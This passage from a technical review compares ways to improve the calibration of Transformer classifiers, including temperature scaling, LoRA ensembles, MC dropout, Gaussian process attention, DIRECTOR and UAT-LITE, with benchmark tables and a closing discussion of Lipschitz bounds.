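For an underconfident network, the temperature $T$ is below 1, so better calibration requires *more* sensitive logits. In the ImageNet tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and from 0.038 to 0.021 for the older vision Transformer.

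A single temperature cannot correct both underconfidence and overconfidence. Prompt-tuned CLIP would need a $T$ below 1 on the classes used for tuning and above 1 on new ones. A temperature fitted to clean images may also be wrong for corrupted ones. At the two most severe levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. EVA is underconfident on clean images, and corruption partly offsets this by lowering accuracy relative to confidence. Scaling had already removed the underconfidence, so corruption made the network overconfident.

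### Ensembles

Ensembles reduce confidence when their members disagree about the top class. If one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the ensemble's averaged probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The models' average confidence is 0.8, but the ensemble's is 0.6. Averaging cannot raise confidence above the members' average, so it tends to help when the members are overconfident.

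Monte Carlo (MC) dropout is similar to ensembling but takes less compute. Dropout switches off random units during training. MC dropout also does this at inference and averages the predictions from several passes through one network. The table gives the CIFAR-100 results of Halbheer and colleagues, with 16 members in each ensemble.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, full fine-tuning | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.181 |
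| One network, LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.671 |
| MC dropout | 77.1% | 0.055 | 1.138 |
| Sixteen separate networks | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.745 |
| LoRA ensemble | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.587 |

The LoRA ensemble gives each member its own low-rank corrections to a shared network. Compared with 16 separate networks, it has about 14 times fewer parameters, needs nine times less memory at inference and processes single images more than five times faster, but takes about as long to train. A single LoRA network was about as accurate as the 16 separate networks and much better calibrated.

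On CIFAR-100, the LoRA ensemble had better accuracy and NLL than the single LoRA network but a higher ECE. The ensemble was underconfident because averaging raised accuracy without raising confidence to match. On the skin images, the ensemble was slightly overconfident, and averaging cut ECE from 0.085 to 0.037.

### Gaussian process attention

Gaussian process attention gives each output a spread as well as a value. It treats the keys as the inputs of training examples, the values as noisy observations and the queries as test inputs. Let $K_{QK}$ be the matrix of similarities between queries and keys, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The usual formulas for a Gaussian process then give

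$$\text{mean} = K_{QK}(K_{KK} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}V, \qquad \text{covariance} = K_{QQ} - K_{QK}(K_{KK} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{KQ}.$$

The layer can pass on random draws from this distribution, so that its uncertainty affects the layers above.

This is not distance awareness in SNGP's sense, because the "training examples" are other tokens of the same input. If the query and key matrices are tied, all the similarity matrices equal a single matrix $K$, and the covariance simplifies to $\sigma^2K(K + \sigma^2I)^{-1}$. No token's variance can then exceed $\sigma^2$, however strange the image. In an input of 256 identical tokens, each token has a variance of only 0.004 when $\sigma^2$ and the similarity of a token to itself are both 1, even if the training data contain nothing like that input. Training can still affect the variance through the learned weights.

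The main versions differ in flexibility and in how much computation they need. Sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA), from 2023, requires tied matrices, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of tokens, or the square in one variant. KEP-SVGP allows separate matrices by using two Gaussian processes, based on the matrices $K_{QK}K_{QK}^\top$ and $K_{QK}^\top K_{QK}$, which are symmetric even when $K_{QK}$ is not.

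Mahfoozi and colleagues introduced RFF-GPA in October 2026. It approximates the similarities with random Fourier features, as SNGP's output layer does. The matrix to invert then has a fixed size, so doubling the number of tokens only doubles the computation. A variant called RFF-CGP also allows separate query and key matrices. Mahfoozi and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same backbone and training procedure, and tested them on corrupted images.

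| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Accuracy, worst corruption | ECE, worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 71.5% | 0.837 | 0.065 | 50.3% | 0.209 |
| SNGP | 72.7% | 0.807 | 0.063 | 50.8% | 0.207 |
| SGPA | 66.5% | 0.948 | 0.025 | 44.1% | 0.161 |
| RFF-GPA | 75.9% | 0.713 | 0.046 | 51.4% | 0.160 |
| RFF-CGP | 73.7% | 0.802 | 0.066 | 49.0% | 0.197 |

RFF-GPA improved both accuracy and calibration, while temperature scaling lowered the ordinary Transformer's expected calibration error (ECE) only to 0.062. SGPA had the lowest ECE on clean images but lost five points of accuracy. On the most corrupted images, every method was still badly calibrated. RFF-CGP did better on text, with the lowest ECE on two of three datasets.

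In this comparison, SNGP trained normally and was more accurate than the ordinary Transformer on all six datasets. Dot-product attention alone therefore does not explain why SNGP failed on the pretrained vision Transformer that Halbheer and colleagues tested. The result fits the explanation that strict spectral normalisation damaged the pretrained weights.

### DIRECTOR

In February 2026, Dao and colleagues introduced DIRECTOR, which replaces the blocks of a trained Transformer with one small network, applied repeatedly. They treat the features moving through the blocks as steps in a diffusion process, the kind of gradual random transformation behind many image generators. At each step, the network uses the current features and the step number to predict a mean and a spread for the next features. Training brings the predicted mean and spread closer to those of the original blocks and penalises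 wrong classifications.

For CIFAR, the replacement has 2.7 million parameters, compared with 6.2 million in the original vision Transformer. It takes 1.75 hours to train, on top of 3.85 hours for the original. The table compares methods on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer Transformer and includes resource use where the researchers measured it.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Inference time | Memory |
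|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 83.8% | 0.125 | 1.09 | 1.3 s | 0.15 GB |
| Temperature scaling | 83.8% | 0.092 | 0.66 | – | – |
| MC dropout | 84.1% | 0.095 | 0.84 | – | – |
| SGPA | 75.6% | 0.019 | 0.71 | 4.5 s | 0.58 GB |
| KEP-SVGP, last layer | 84.5% | 0.109 | 0.82 | 1.5 s | 0.29 GB |
| KEP-SVGP, all layers | 82.7% | 0.070 | 0.59 | 2.1 s | 0.33 GB |
| DIRECTOR, from KEP-SVGP in all layers | 84.7% | 0.052 | 0.48 | 1.7 s | 0.10 GB |
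| Ensemble of ordinary Transformers | 87.2% | 0.027 | 0.51 | – | – |

DIRECTOR had the lowest NLL. The ensemble was more accurate and had about half DIRECTOR's ECE, but it needs a full pass through each member.

Temperature scaling may work better than this table suggests. At the temperature that minimises NLL, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit under the model's own probabilities. If the network still puts nine percentage points too much probability on its top class, the average under its own probabilities will usually be higher, so the fitted temperature was probably too low for the test images. DIRECTOR built from an ordinary Transformer still had a lower ECE than the Transformer itself when both used temperature scaling (0.057 compared with 0.092), but this comparison may also understate how well temperature scaling can work.

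It is also unclear how much of DIRECTOR's gain comes from modelling uncertainty. An ordinary Transformer has no spread to copy, so when Dao and colleagues started from one, they dropped the part of the training loss that copies it. ECE still fell from 0.125 to 0.097, about the same as with temperature scaling. In a separate test, they used a plain MLP as the small network, which reduced ECE to 0.014 and accuracy to 81.2%. So the choice of network affected calibration more than the diffusion approach did.

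DIRECTOR did not solve overconfidence on corrupted images, where MC dropout had similar accuracy and a lower ECE (0.196) than any version of DIRECTOR. On the large, underconfident vision Transformer described earlier, DIRECTOR cut ECE from 0.180 to 0.016, mainly by raising confidence. On Qwen-2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters, it cut ECE only slightly, from 0.059 to 0.055.

### Random attention at inference

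Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, use dropout to alter the attention scores of a trained model, without retraining it. The method runs the model several times and measures how much each token's initial vector varies between passes. If this variation is $U_i$ for token $i$, the default version changes its scores to

$$\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij}\,e^{-\lambda U_i},$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed number. Hossain and colleagues describe this as reducing the influence of unstable tokens. But the default version shrinks all of an unstable token's own scores by the same factor, which only makes its attention more even. If $\lambda U_i = 0.1$, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.638, 0.258 and 0.104 instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

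Across three language tasks, UAT-LITE lowered BERT's average ECE from 0.107 to 0.096, a reduction of about 10%, although the abstract gives about 20%. ECE rose on one of the tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. MC dropout with the same number of passes achieved an average of 0.089, and temperature scaling achieved 0.037. Combining UAT-LITE with temperature scaling gave 0.038, no better than temperature scaling alone. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 71.0%.

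UAT-LITE took 1,427 milliseconds per batch with ten passes, compared with 63 for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend it for offline use or for selected difficult inputs, and present it as a complement to temperature scaling.

SNGP had the lowest average ECE of any method in the same test, at 0.010. However, the table does not give the corresponding accuracy, and a model that has learned little can also have a low ECE.

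### What a Lipschitz constraint could add

The remedies above improve average results on test data. A Lipschitz bound would apply to every input, including ones unlike any in the test set. It would also need only one forward pass, as do temperature scaling and a single LoRA network, whereas ensembles and MC dropout need several.

The Lipschitz bound guarantees stability within the certified radius $M/(\sqrt2L)$, where $M$ is the winning logit's margin and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. Temperature scaling divides both by $T$, so it does not change the radius. A constraint during training can increase the radius if it reduces $L$ by a larger factor than $M$. Chiron and colleagues constrained $L$ in convolutional networks and obtained models that were well calibrated and more resistant to attack, but less accurate. Researchers have not shown the same for a Transformer, and Ye and colleagues'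 proof does not give LRFormer a valid bound on its logits.

A Lipschitz bound cannot guarantee calibration, because calibration depends on the labels as well as the network. Suppose someone relabeled every cat in the test set as a dog, every dog as a ship, and so on. The network's Lipschitz constant and confidence would stay the same, but nearly all its correct predictions would become wrong.

The skin-lesion test is the only direct comparison between LRFormer and some of these remedies. The single LoRA network had a higher ECE than LRFormer, but it was nine points more accurate and had a lower NLL (0.569). The LoRA ensemble had better average scores than LRFormer on all three measures, including accuracy (88.0%) and NLL (0.342).
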